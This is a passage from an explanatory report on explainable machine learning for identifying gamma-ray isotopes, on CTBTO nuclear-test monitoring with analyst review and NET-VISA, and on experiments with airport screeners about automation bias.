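The effect of a peak depends on which others are present. Adding the 637 keV peak to an empty spectrum raises the output by 0.05, but adding it after the 364 keV peak raises it by 0.35. SHAP therefore averages over every order in which the peaks could be added. Three peaks have six orders. The 364 keV peak adds 0.40 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.50 when it follows only the 284 keV peak, 0.70 when it follows only the 637 keV peak, and 0.80 in the two orders where it comes last:

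(0.40 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 6 = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.20 for the 637 keV peak and 0.10 for the 284 keV peak. Together with the starting value, the shares add up to the network's output: 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.95. In general,

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where *f*(*x*) is the output for spectrum *x*, φ₀ is the output to expect before considering any of the *M* inputs, and each other φ is one input's share. A negative share means that the input counted against the isotope. A screen can display the shares by colouring the spectrum.

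The shares add up whether or not the network's answer is right. If the source were really barium-133, the 0.95 would divide in the same way, because SHAP accounts for the network's output and uses no information about the true source.

### Earlier attempts

Researchers had tried other methods before SHAP became common in this field. *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification* (Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) reviews these attempts and compares four methods on one network. Saliency mapping measures how much the output would change if the count in each energy bin changed slightly. An earlier team had found that it correctly highlighted the main peak of caesium-137 but not the strong 60 keV peak of americium-241, even though their model identified americium almost perfectly. Grad-CAM, a form of class activation mapping, traces the answer back to positions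 in the network's last layer of filters. LIME makes many altered copies of a spectrum and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs for them.

The network in the comparison had 674,315 weights. Bandstra and colleagues trained it on simulated one-second spectra of city streets, with 24 kinds of source. For a caesium spectrum, all four methods highlighted the peak at 662 keV. For thallium-201, which has most of its counts between 40 and 80 keV, saliency mapping marked regions throughout the spectrum, Grad-CAM marked only the region below 40 keV, and LIME and SHAP both marked 60 to 80 keV. The team suspected that the very high counts at low energies had distorted the saliency mapping and Grad-CAM results. They recommended SHAP over LIME because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

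SHAP still requires some choices. The team grouped the spectrum's 256 bins into 64 blocks, but even these have about 18 billion billion combinations, so the program tried a random sample of them. The team replaced each removed block with average background, scaled to the number of counts in the block. Programs for photographs often fill the gap with an average colour, but filling it with the average count of a whole spectrum would create a strange feature that the network might respond to.

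The network correctly classified only 31% of the test spectra, many of which contained very weak sources, so clear explanations do not show that a classifier is accurate.

### Sixty-five isotopes in germanium spectra

*Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,600 real spectra from germanium detectors. They came from nuclear forensics research at PNNL and were recorded on tens of instruments. A typical spectrum contained about nine isotopes from a list of 65, and the collection included more than 800 different combinations of isotopes. The rarest isotopes appeared in about 1% of the spectra and the most common in 48%.

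Commercial software located the peaks, and analysts then refitted them and corrected the software's list of isotopes. The models received only the sizes of the fitted peaks, sorted into 359 slots for the known gamma-ray energies of the 65 isotopes, and learned to reproduce the analysts' lists. The study therefore tests whether software can name the isotopes after an expert has checked the peaks.

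The team trained one neural network for all 65 isotopes, 65 separate networks for one isotope each, and a set of XGBoost models. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. For comparison, the team ran Genie 2000, a commercial program that matches peaks against a library, with the same 65 isotopes.

On test spectra from the main collection, XGBoost had an F-score of 0.97, with precision and recall weighted equally. Both neural-network approaches scored about 0.95, and Genie 2000 scored 0.84. All the programs had lower recall, precision or both on 123 more recent spectra that the team had kept separate.

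| Program | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 65 separate networks | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Single network | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Genie 2000 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

For every 100 isotopes present in these newer spectra, Genie 2000 found 97 and also reported about 46 that were absent. XGBoost found 92 and reported eight that were absent, so its list would have about 38 fewer false entries but omit five more real isotopes. Emmons and colleagues describe the models' recall as nearly perfect, which fits the first test better than the second. An analyst can delete a false entry after looking at the spectrum, but has less reason to search for an isotope that isn't on the list. At a port, where one of those five isotopes might be a threat, Genie 2000's longer list could be safer.

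### Useful context and accidental context

Cadmium-109 shows why the models produced fewer false entries. Its only useful peak, at 88 keV, lies close to an X-ray from lead. On the newer spectra, only 45% of Genie 2000's cadmium reports were correct, compared with all of XGBoost's, though XGBoost found only 84% of the cadmium. According to SHAP, XGBoost mainly used the size of the 88 keV peak relative to nearby background peaks, which is a sensible way to tell cadmium from lead.

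The single neural network gave the same answer for the same spectrum partly because of peaks from chemically similar isotopes. Chemists at the laboratory separate samples by element before measuring them, so similar elements may often appear together. This association may be useless for a box in a truck, even if it is reliable in the laboratory. The models also missed cadmium in some samples that contained stronger silver isotopes, a combination that occurred fewer than ten times in the main collection.

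For niobium-97, the context comes from physics. It has a half-life of about 72 minutes, so it soon disappears unless zirconium-97 is present to produce more of it. SHAP attributed large shares of the identification to both niobium's own peak and zirconium's peak at 743 keV. A spectroscopist would accept both as evidence. But because the model depended on the zirconium peak, it missed the niobium in one spectrum where the peak search failed to find that peak.

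Yttrium-93 was rare in the collection, and XGBoost's predictions of it depended strongly on other short-lived isotopes. In one case, the models predicted yttrium-93 where the analysts had not detected it, because the sample contained strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24. These isotopes had tended to occur in the same samples as yttrium-93, but none of them decays into it.

The niobium and yttrium explanations look similar on a chart because both attribute the identification to the peaks of other isotopes. Only someone who knows which isotopes decay into which can tell that just one explanation is sound.

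SHAP is more clearly useful to the people who build and check the models. The team learned from the yttrium chart that the training data needed more varied examples of rare isotopes. They had tried repeating their existing rare examples, but the resulting models did worse on new spectra.

### A correct answer for a bad reason

A model can also give the right answer for a reason that will later fail. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) trained one model on 64 measured lanthanum bromide spectra and another on a large simulated set and then the same 64 spectra. The first model was right 80% of the time and the second 96%.

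The team then used SHAP to examine how both models identified molybdenum-99. This isotope decays into technetium-99m, so its spectrum contains technetium's peak at 140.5 keV as well as molybdenum's own peak at 739.5 keV. The first model relied entirely on the technetium peak. That can give the right answer for a molybdenum source, but technetium is common in hospital patients, and the model often confused the two isotopes. The second model used both peaks, which together distinguish molybdenum from technetium.

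For plutonium-239, the first model relied mainly on a band of low energies where counts are high, which suggested that it had fitted accidental features of its few training examples. The second relied most on a group of peaks that spectroscopists commonly use. According to the paper, training on simulations first may make a model's identifications easier to interpret even when its accuracy for an isotope is no better. An agency that compared only the accuracy figures would miss this difference.

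In their later study, Lalor and colleagues used SHAP in the same way to look for the cause of the potassium errors described earlier.

### What a spectroscopist would cite

Besides listing the important peaks, a spectroscopist explains an identification by noting which peaks are missing and how strong the peaks are relative to each other. For example, iodine-131 has its strongest peak at 364 keV and barium-133 at 356 keV, too close together for a sodium iodide detector to separate. The spectroscopist would therefore look for iodine's other peak at 637 keV, which barium lacks. Barium emits gamma rays at 276 keV in about 7% of its decays and at 303 keV in about 18%, so its 303 keV peak should be roughly two and a half times as strong as its 276 keV peak, after allowing for the detector's efficiency and any shielding.

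A missing peak is evidence against an isotope only if the detector should have recorded the peak. Suppose an isotope's second peak is a tenth as strong as its first. If the first contains 400 counts, the second should contain 40. A background of 60 counts typically varies by about √60, or 8, by chance, so a missing second peak is strong evidence against the isotope. In a measurement a tenth as long, the second peak should contain only 4 counts, and the background of 6 varies by about 2.4, so a missing peak means little.

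Bandstra and colleagues developed a way to bring SHAP closer to this kind of argument. Their network correctly gave one spectrum an 88.5% probability of being iodine-131 and a 9.0% probability of being barium-133. The two SHAP explanations looked similar because both mostly highlighted the region around the main peak. The team therefore removed what the explanations had in common. With **I** for the list of iodine shares and **B** for the list of barium shares, the contrast is

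(**B** · **I** / **I** · **I**) × **I** − **B**

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Take three regions: the main peak, 250 to 300 keV, and 600 to 650 keV. If the iodine shares are (3, 0, 1) and the barium shares are (3, 1, 0), the fraction is 9/10, and the contrast is

(2.7, 0, 0.9) − (3, 1, 0) = (−0.3, −1, 0.9)

The main peak almost cancels out. The middle region points to barium and the last to iodine. These numbers are invented, but the real contrast had the same pattern, which matches what a spectroscopist would say about the two isotopes.

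SHAP gives each peak a share of the credit for an identification but doesn't show whether the peaks are in the right proportions, so it could credit both of barium's smaller peaks even if their sizes were reversed. How it treats a missing peak depends on what the program puts in place of the parts of the spectrum it removes. If it uses background, replacing an empty region changes almost nothing, so the region may get a share near zero even though the missing peak rules out an isotope. Emmons and colleagues instead compared each spectrum with a set of other spectra, so a missing peak could count against an isotope.

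### The same highlight for a specialist and an officer

Bandstra and colleagues expect explanations to help users in the field trust the results and resolve alarms more efficiently. They tested the explanations on a network but not on users.

One of the paper's examples shows why the claim may not hold for an officer. The network labelled a xenon-133 source as thallium-201 with 84% confidence. The explanations for both isotopes highlighted the region from 50 to 100 keV, where both emit radiation, so an officer would see a confident answer and a plausible highlighted region. Only someone who knew what each isotope should look like, such as a specialist, could use the contrast between the two explanations. They could see that the network had lowered xenon's score because of weak emission between 90 and 100 keV, and ask whether shielding, the likely cause of the error, had changed the spectrum.

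An explanation improves oversight only if it leads people to question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose ten of a detector's 100 identifications are wrong, and an officer who can't tell which ones they are sends 20 of the 100 to reachback. On average, this catches two of the errors. If highlighted peaks make every answer look more convincing and the officer sends only five, the average falls to half an error. A specialist who saw the same highlights might question 12 and catch eight of the errors. These numbers are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones by showing officers a mixture of right and wrong identifications, with and without highlights. Until it does, it has no good reason to count highlighted peaks as a safeguard against automation bias.

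### What might serve an officer better

A well-calibrated confidence score is easier to act on, because a procedure can tell officers to send every answer below a certain score to a specialist. The score has to be calibrated on real spectra. In the 2024 study by Lalor and colleagues, further training on 64 real spectra cut the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 24 percentage points to 3; the model had previously been trained only on simulations. Even then, the score is reliable only for sources and conditions like those in the test, and it doesn't account for how rare threats are.

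The instrument could also check the network's answer against known physics. A separate program would look for the reported isotope's main peaks, compare their sizes and flag any peak the answer left unexplained. This would probably have caught the yttrium error. SHAP shows how the network used the spectrum, whereas this check tests whether the spectrum supports the answer. The officer needs to see only whether the answer passed. A correct answer will sometimes fail when the source is weak or shielded, so a failure should send the spectrum to a specialist and never clear the object.

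Another option is a model that is simpler in its workings or in its inputs. XGBoost beat the neural networks in the PNNL study, but the team tried between 100 and 200 trees for each isotope, so a full set of 65 models could contain as many as 13,000 trees, too many for anyone to read from end to end. Each input, however, is a peak that a spectroscopist can look up. *Dense Autoencoders, Clustering Techniques, and Semi-Supervised Learning for HPGe Gamma-Spectra* (Lonsway, Truax and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tests inputs without such a meaning, which a network had compressed from whole spectra. It reports an average F-score of 0.85 for these, also with 65 isotopes. The two studies had different aims, so comparing this score with the PNNL study's 0.97 is not a fair test of the inputs, but the comparison gives no sign that readable inputs reduce accuracy.

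### Building physics into the model

The Energy Department has argued for going further and building physical knowledge into the model from the start. Angela Sheffield, who managed NNSA's research programme, said that standard AI "won't cut it" for detecting nuclear proliferation because the data are too noisy and sparse (NNSA, 2021). *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarises the research behind this view.

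One problem is that networks take shortcuts. Thomas Grimes of PNNL described a trial in which information about the background alone predicted the correct class about 80% of the time. A network could therefore have scored well without learning anything about the object itself. Grimes trained the network so that its features contained no information about the background, after which the background predicted the class no better than guessing. On data from buildings' electrical systems, this training reduced errors by 25%.

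Dave Osthus of Los Alamos used readings from six gamma-ray detectors at an Oak Ridge site to work out where a radioactive source had travelled. In a simulation, three models fitted the readings about equally well. The first had the source jumping about erratically. The second limited its speed, but the path still wandered. The third also kept the source on the roads, and only this one reproduced the true route. The third model also worked with a real source that travelled around a building. A good fit to the data was not enough to identify the true route, and a person could easily inspect the added knowledge about speed and roads.

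Building the physical structure of signals into a network can also make it smaller. Mark Adams of Oak Ridge connected each unit in a network's first layer only to a base frequency and its harmonics, because electrical signals come in such groups. This cut the adjustable weights from a billion to three million, and the accuracy of the simplest network rose from 17% to 70%. A gamma-ray network could in principle group the peaks of each isotope in the same way.

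These results support the department's case, although the speakers mostly described their own methods and some of the best figures come from electrical data. The case is also hard to test as a whole because the field has not agreed on what counts as building in knowledge. The workshop's list of methods includes generating synthetic training data, which would mean that the Oak Ridge detector that failed to recognise real plutonium and uranium already had physics built into it.

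Built-in knowledge can also keep evidence out of an explanation. The 359 slots in the PNNL study are a sensible use of physics, but a peak that matches none of them never reaches the model, so SHAP can't highlight it.

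## Nuclear test monitoring, where analysts review automatic results

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring network and had certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities by February 2026 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Software has drawn up the network's initial lists of events for more than two decades and has become much better at it, but specialists still review the results.

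### From a station to a reviewed bulletin

Most of the stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, or very low-pitched sound in the air. They send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre. For seismic data, software there divides the average signal over a short, recent period by the average over a longer one. If the ground usually moves by 2 units and the latest average is 9, the ratio is 4.5, and a detector with a threshold of 4 registers a detection. This method works for a signal of any shape, which makes it robust, but it doesn't use the information in the shape (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

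A detection at one station may be local noise, so another program, Global Association, looks for a place, time and magnitude that would explain detections at several stations. It lays a grid over the Earth and tests combinations of detections at each point. The centre issues a first list of events after about one hour, a second after four and a third after six. It uses the earlier lists to request data from auxiliary stations, so the later lists are based on more data.

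Analysts start from the third list. They reject events that the software put together by chance, correct the arrival times and types of waves, separate events that the software merged, and search for ones it missed. Events that meet a minimum rule, such as detection by three seismic stations, enter the Late Event Bulletin. Those that meet a stricter rule also enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, one of the centre's main products. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, count 815,005 events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin between 2000 and 2024, or about 90 a day.

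Software then screens the reviewed events. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, it is expected to rule out 32% as natural or non-nuclear, skip 35% as too small, and lack enough data to assess 19%. It can assess the remaining 14% but not rule them out, which does not mean they are suspicious.

Seismic waves can indicate an explosion, but only radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters and measure what the filters catch, often with a germanium detector. Software identifies the isotopes in each spectrum, and an analyst checks the results before the centre issues a reviewed report. The analyst uses much the same skill as reachback specialists, but the CTBTO's review is routine and does not depend on someone at the station having doubts.

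### What the analysts change

The automatic lists need heavy editing. Between July 2018 and July 2019, about 56% of the events on the third list were not in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Some of these were real events that too few stations had recorded, so the figure overstates the errors. The list also missed about 30% of the events in the bulletin. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues found that many of the wave arrivals in automatic events needed correction, and that several events no longer qualified as events once analysts had removed the invalid detections.

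Estimates of how many events analysts add vary widely. Wang, Bittner and colleagues found 167,966 additions between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day, in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023). These made up 27% of the Late Event Bulletin when they matched events by identification number, but 36% when they compared the two lists directly with a program. An automatic event keeps its number even if an analyst rebuilds it almost completely, which may explain part of the difference. For the stricter bulletin, Ali and Alamneh put the additions at about 17%, whereas Kitov estimates that 40% of its events did not start from the automatic list.

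Most of the events that analysts add are small, but not all. Wang and colleagues traced one magnitude 4.4 event near the coast of South America, which eight seismic stations had detected. The software had identified the type of wave correctly at only one of them. It put the event on its first list but dropped it from the second and third, and an analyst had to restore it. At one of the eight stations, the software had correctly labelled only 130 of the 1,913 arrivals that analysts identified as Pn, a wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle.

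North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a magnitude of only 4.1, and the same software detected it without help. The software has detected all six North Korean tests, but six cases provide little evidence about whether it will detect the next one, just as a short run of clean trials provides little evidence of a portal's reliability.

### NET-VISA

In 2009 the CTBTO asked machine-learning researchers for help, and one result was NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis). It uses the same detections as Global Association but combines them differently. It treats a detection as the first wave from a possible event and calculates where and when that event could have happened. It then reassigns detections and adjusts the event's location, depth, time and magnitude to improve the fit. Finally, it discards events that explain the data no better than noise would.

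In simplified form, it compares two explanations of the same data:

score = P(event) × P(data | event) / P(data | no event)

where P(event) is the probability that an event occurs at that place and time, before considering the data. Suppose this is 1 in 1,000, and that three stations have each recorded a signal that is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. The score is 20³ × 0.001 = 8. Now suppose that a fourth station recorded nothing, although it had an 80% chance of detecting such an event. Its silence multiplies the score by about 0.2, which leaves 1.6, and a second silent station of the same kind would reduce it to 0.32. NET-VISA would keep the event in the first case and drop it in the second. (These numbers are invented.) Standard software makes little use of silent stations, which *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for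 Classification*, a 2026 preprint, identifies as a key weakness. It is the same kind of evidence as a missing peak in a gamma-ray spectrum.

Some experts worried about P(event) because NET-VISA bases it largely on where earthquakes have happened before, and a secret test might take place somewhere with none. The developers gave every location some probability, then checked the effect on the score for North Korea's 2013 test. The event scored 821.5 on the program's scale, including a penalty of only 12.7 for its location. This is reassuring for a test of that size, but the penalty would matter more for a much weaker test, which would have a lower score to begin with.

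*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than Global Association. The reduction was similar in live operation in 2018 and 2019.

| For every 100 events on the old automatic list | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the program's list | 100 | 116 |
| Events with no counterpart in the reviewed bulletin | 56 | 61 |
| Share of the reviewed bulletin that the program found | 70% | 86% |

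The share of missed events fell from 30% to 14%, but analysts would have had slightly more events to throw out. The comparison may be unfair to NET-VISA, because analysts built the bulletin mainly from the old list, and any real event they overlooked counts as an error if NET-VISA reports it. In an earlier trial, two analysts returned to three days that had already been reviewed and examined 116 extra events that NET-VISA had proposed. They accepted 42 as real events that the first review had missed, and six of those met the stricter rule.

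NET-VISA has still not replaced the old program. Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed the third list first and then pressed a button to see what NET-VISA would add. Arora, its main developer, reports that this yields about 10% more events in the reviewed bulletin. In June 2023, the CTBTO was still developing the program for operational use (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). Two years later, Ali and Alamneh listed NET-VISA among the tools analysts use to find missed events and recommended building it into the automatic process.

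Part of the caution concerns how NET-VISA learns. Every week it updates its estimates of how each station behaves from recent analyst-reviewed bulletins. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, explains that experts feared an error during this training could interrupt operations. The paper describes an alternative that trains the program on about ten years of data. In a trial covering eight weeks, this raised the share of reviewed events that NET-VISA found from 77% to 78%. The gain is tiny, but a model that stays the same from week to week is easier to test and trust.

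Shashkin and colleagues also judge the program by a measure in which one missed event counts about as much as ten false ones. Others could reasonably choose a different ratio, and because this one is explicit, they can argue against it.

NET-VISA also depends on the specialists for its weekly training, which uses each event they restore or reject. If the CTBTO cut the review to save money, the software would soon be training on its own output.

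### A 98% average and one rare spectrum

Machine learning has progressed less on the radionuclide spectra. *Computer Analyst*, presented by Archambault, Truax and colleagues at a CTBTO conference in 2025, describes a neural network that helps interpret the results of Genie 2000, the commercial peak-matching program. Their laboratory, PNNL, holds more than 100,000 spectra that its spectroscopists have analysed over several decades. For this work, the spectroscopists selected and checked 1,120 germanium spectra by hand. Average accuracy was 97.96% with a list of 25 isotopes, 98.18% with 34 and 98.25% with 51.

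The spectra came from the laboratory's own samples, which ranged from environmental monitoring to medical isotopes and nuclear power. Results on them indicate how well the network reproduces the judgement of PNNL's specialists on such samples, but spectra from CTBTO station filters may look different. Archambault and colleagues suggest that automation could reduce analysts' unconscious biases, but a network trained on the analysts' answers can also pick up those biases. The team used LIME, one of the explanation methods described earlier, to show which features had influenced a result.

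Average accuracy over many isotopes is also a very poor measure of how well a program detects the one that matters. If a program checks 1,000 spectra for 51 isotopes, it gives 51,000 yes-or-no answers. If a telltale fission product is present in just one spectrum, a program that never reports it is still right about it in the other 999, and the single miss lowers the overall average by 0.002 percentage points. If the published accuracy of 98.25% includes correct reports of absence, it is compatible with finding that isotope every time or never. Recall for each isotope would distinguish between these cases.

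False reports are also a problem. The treaty provides for 80 radionuclide stations. If each produced one spectrum a day and software wrongly reported a suspicious isotope in 2% of them, there would be about 580 false reports a year. If one real test a decade left traces in five spectra, fewer than one report in a thousand would come from a test, so accusations based on the software alone would almost always be wrong. The 2% error rate is tolerable because a small group of specialists can check about 11 reports a week, comparing each with wind patterns and the seismic record.

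### Who decides whether it was a test

The CTBTO supplies data and analysis, and member states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. For example, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 a US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. Floyd said the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

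Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the event and its magnitude, 2.75. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a test, and the data alone could not establish their cause. Floyd's two statements are compatible, but anyone who had read only the first might have thought there was no signal.

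NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, had meanwhile independently found a small signal. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation. It slides the recording of a known event along the new data and calculates, at each position,

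*c* = Σ *xᵢtᵢ* / √(Σ *xᵢ*² × Σ *tᵢ*²)

where *x* is the new data and *t* the known recording. If *t* is (1, −2, 1) and *x* is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), *c* is 1, the highest possible value, although the new signal is only a tenth as strong. The method therefore finds weak signals well, but only if an earlier event nearby has left a recording to compare them with. Kitov's search produced 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on the disputed day. The reviewed bulletin has one for that day, more than an hour after the disputed signals. Two-thirds of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed them, and Kitov does not link any to the alleged test.

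CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date but judged the public evidence inconclusive. SWP (2026), a German policy institute, also found the seismic evidence inconclusive, but advised Germany to take a possible violation seriously, partly because China had not offered a convincing explanation. That advice was a political judgement, which a better detector could not replace.

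Shared data let experts with no stake in the accusation confirm that there was a signal and show that it could not support Yeaw's confidence on its own. They could not check any secret intelligence behind the claim, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any. Researchers can obtain the raw recordings under a free contract but may not publish them, as *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* (2024) notes. States can also withhold data. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 US report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

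Inspectors might one day settle such cases on site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes software for measuring the debris of very small tests. The team simulated 66 million cases and trained an XGBoost model on ratios between gamma-ray peaks. The model correctly classified whether a test's yield exceeded the equivalent of 1 kg of TNT more than 95% of the time, even for tests within 100 g of that limit. However, all the data were simulated, and the Oak Ridge detector also did well in simulation but failed on real plutonium.

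The nuclear powers generally read the treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The spectrum reflects how much energy the test released but contains no direct sign of whether the reaction sustained itself. Even perfect software for analyzing the spectrum would therefore not directly show whether a test broke the treaty, unless states agreed to replace the present standard with a limit on yield.

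### Why a port can't simply copy this

CTBTO analysts receive their working list six hours after the data arrive and can take days to review it. A port officer has only minutes, with a driver waiting and a queue forming behind the truck. In 2016, CBP's portals were raising hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a year, compared with the roughly 33,000 events added to the reviewed bulletin each year. With perhaps ten times the staff, specialists could look at every alarm, but few of them could do it in the time a port allows.

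Reliance on specialists also limits what the CTBTO looks for. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, and the centre does not plan to review smaller events routinely because its analysts could not keep up.

Outside scrutiny would be the hardest part for a port to reproduce. Many governments receive the CTBTO's data, and some would be glad to prove a rival wrong. Truck scans normally stay within one country's agencies, and CBP has little reason to invite others to look for its mistakes. CBP could still copy part of the arrangement by keeping its scans. Kitov could search for a missed event almost six years later because the recordings still existed. CBP could run new software over old scans and learn which loads it should have stopped, though too late to stop them.

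## How well people check automated alarms

Psychologists have mainly used airports to study how well people correct software under the kind of time pressure port officers face. Baggage screeners, like port officers, work while a queue waits and look for threats that almost never appear. Researchers can also test screeners on X-ray images whose contents the researchers already know.

### Who looks at which bag

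At some airports, software draws red frames around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive, and a screener looks at every image and decides which bags to search. Other airports search every bag the software flags, whatever the screener thinks. The arrangement closest to a port's is alarm-only viewing, in which software examines every bag and a person sees only the images it flags.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) calls this "Image on Alarm" and uses it for checked baggage. Steve Karoly, a former TSA official, told HSToday that the software clears most checked bags, so officers can concentrate on a very small percentage. He expected carry-on screening to work the same way soon. Smiths Detection, which CWMD chose to supply new portals, already sells a version for carry-on bags. The company says in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*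 that bags without an alarm move on "without manual inspection".

The arrangements differ in which mistakes a person can correct. Let *h* be the share of threats that the software flags, *c* the share of those correct alarms that the screener accepts, and *u* the share of unflagged threats that the screener spots unaided. Then

probability of stopping a threat = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *u*

If people view only flagged bags, *u* is zero. Searching every flagged bag thoroughly makes *c* equal to one. At ports, *u* has always been close to zero because officers seldom examine a truck that sets off no alarm.

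### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

Automation bias means accepting an automated answer without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alarm, but in security work the more dangerous result is an omission error, in which the person misses a threat because the software gave no alarm. The opposite failure is the cry-wolf effect, where people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones.

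The same screener can wrongly dismiss an alarm and wrongly trust the lack of one in a single shift. Suppose that software flags 75% of bombs and 9% of harmless bags, and that one bag in a million contains a bomb. The software then raises about 90,000 alarms per million bags, of which at most one is correct, and it misses a bomb only once in four million bags. The screener learns to doubt alarms and to trust the software when it raises none, because doing so is right nearly every time.

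Better software can make people less likely to ignore alarms, because fewer of them are false. But when software hardly ever misses, people have less reason to look for themselves, so they are more likely to overlook its rare misses.

### Three experiments with professional screeners

Hügli (also published as Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin bags. Each screener worked with one of three simulated aids, which differed in how many threats they flagged and how many false alarms they raised. The results are in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre that ran the study.

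| Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

As the last two columns show, screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random. But with the aid that flagged 86%, they ignored about half of the true alarms on the harder type of threat. On that type, the screener and the software together did worse than the software would have done alone. Screeners found 79% to 88% of the bombs they had learned to recognise whichever aid they had, even the one that flagged only 21%.

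Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the bombs harder to recognise. They analysed results from 98 screeners, who each judged 384 images with 15 seconds per image. Some screeners had an aid that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 9% of harmless images. Within this group, some saw easier images and others saw harder ones.

| | Easier images | Harder images |
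|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Putting these rates into the formula gives

easier images: 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54

harder images: 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 0.39

The software alone would have caught 75%. If staff had searched every flagged bag and the screeners had still looked for other bombs, the figures would have been about 85% and 80%. Staff would also have searched roughly eight more of every 100 harmless bags. The researchers recommend accepting these extra searches, and their results support this, at least where threats are as hard for screeners to see as these were.

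People did much better in a third experiment. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 screeners whose aid again flagged 75% of bombs, this time with false alarms on 7% of other images. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have spotted at least 60% of the bombs the aid missed, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90. They knew this kind of bomb well from training. The aid's alarms were also correct 60% of the time, compared with 26% in the 2022 experiment, so the screeners had less reason to ignore them.

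In the 2025 experiment, screeners were also more likely to miss a knife when the software put a red frame in the wrong place on the image. The false alarm apparently drew their attention away from the rest of the bag. Knife detection varied by about eight percentage points depending on the type of error the software made.

People therefore add most when they can recognise the threat themselves and the software is weak. Zhou, a researcher at Tsinghua University, found a similar pattern when 18 students screened simulated subway baggage (*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, 2026). Zhou measured how well they separated dangerous bags from safe ones, using the distance *d* between the two bell curves described earlier. Adding a student improved *d* by about 70% when the software was right 70% of the time, and by 11% when it was right 90% of the time.

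Zhou also tried graded messages, such as "Warning" and "Possible safe", in place of a plain "Danger" or "Safe". With the 90% software, students who saw these messages did worse than the software alone. This is weak evidence, because each level of reliability had only six students, but it is a reason to test whether showing officers the software's confidence helps them.

### People miss what they rarely see

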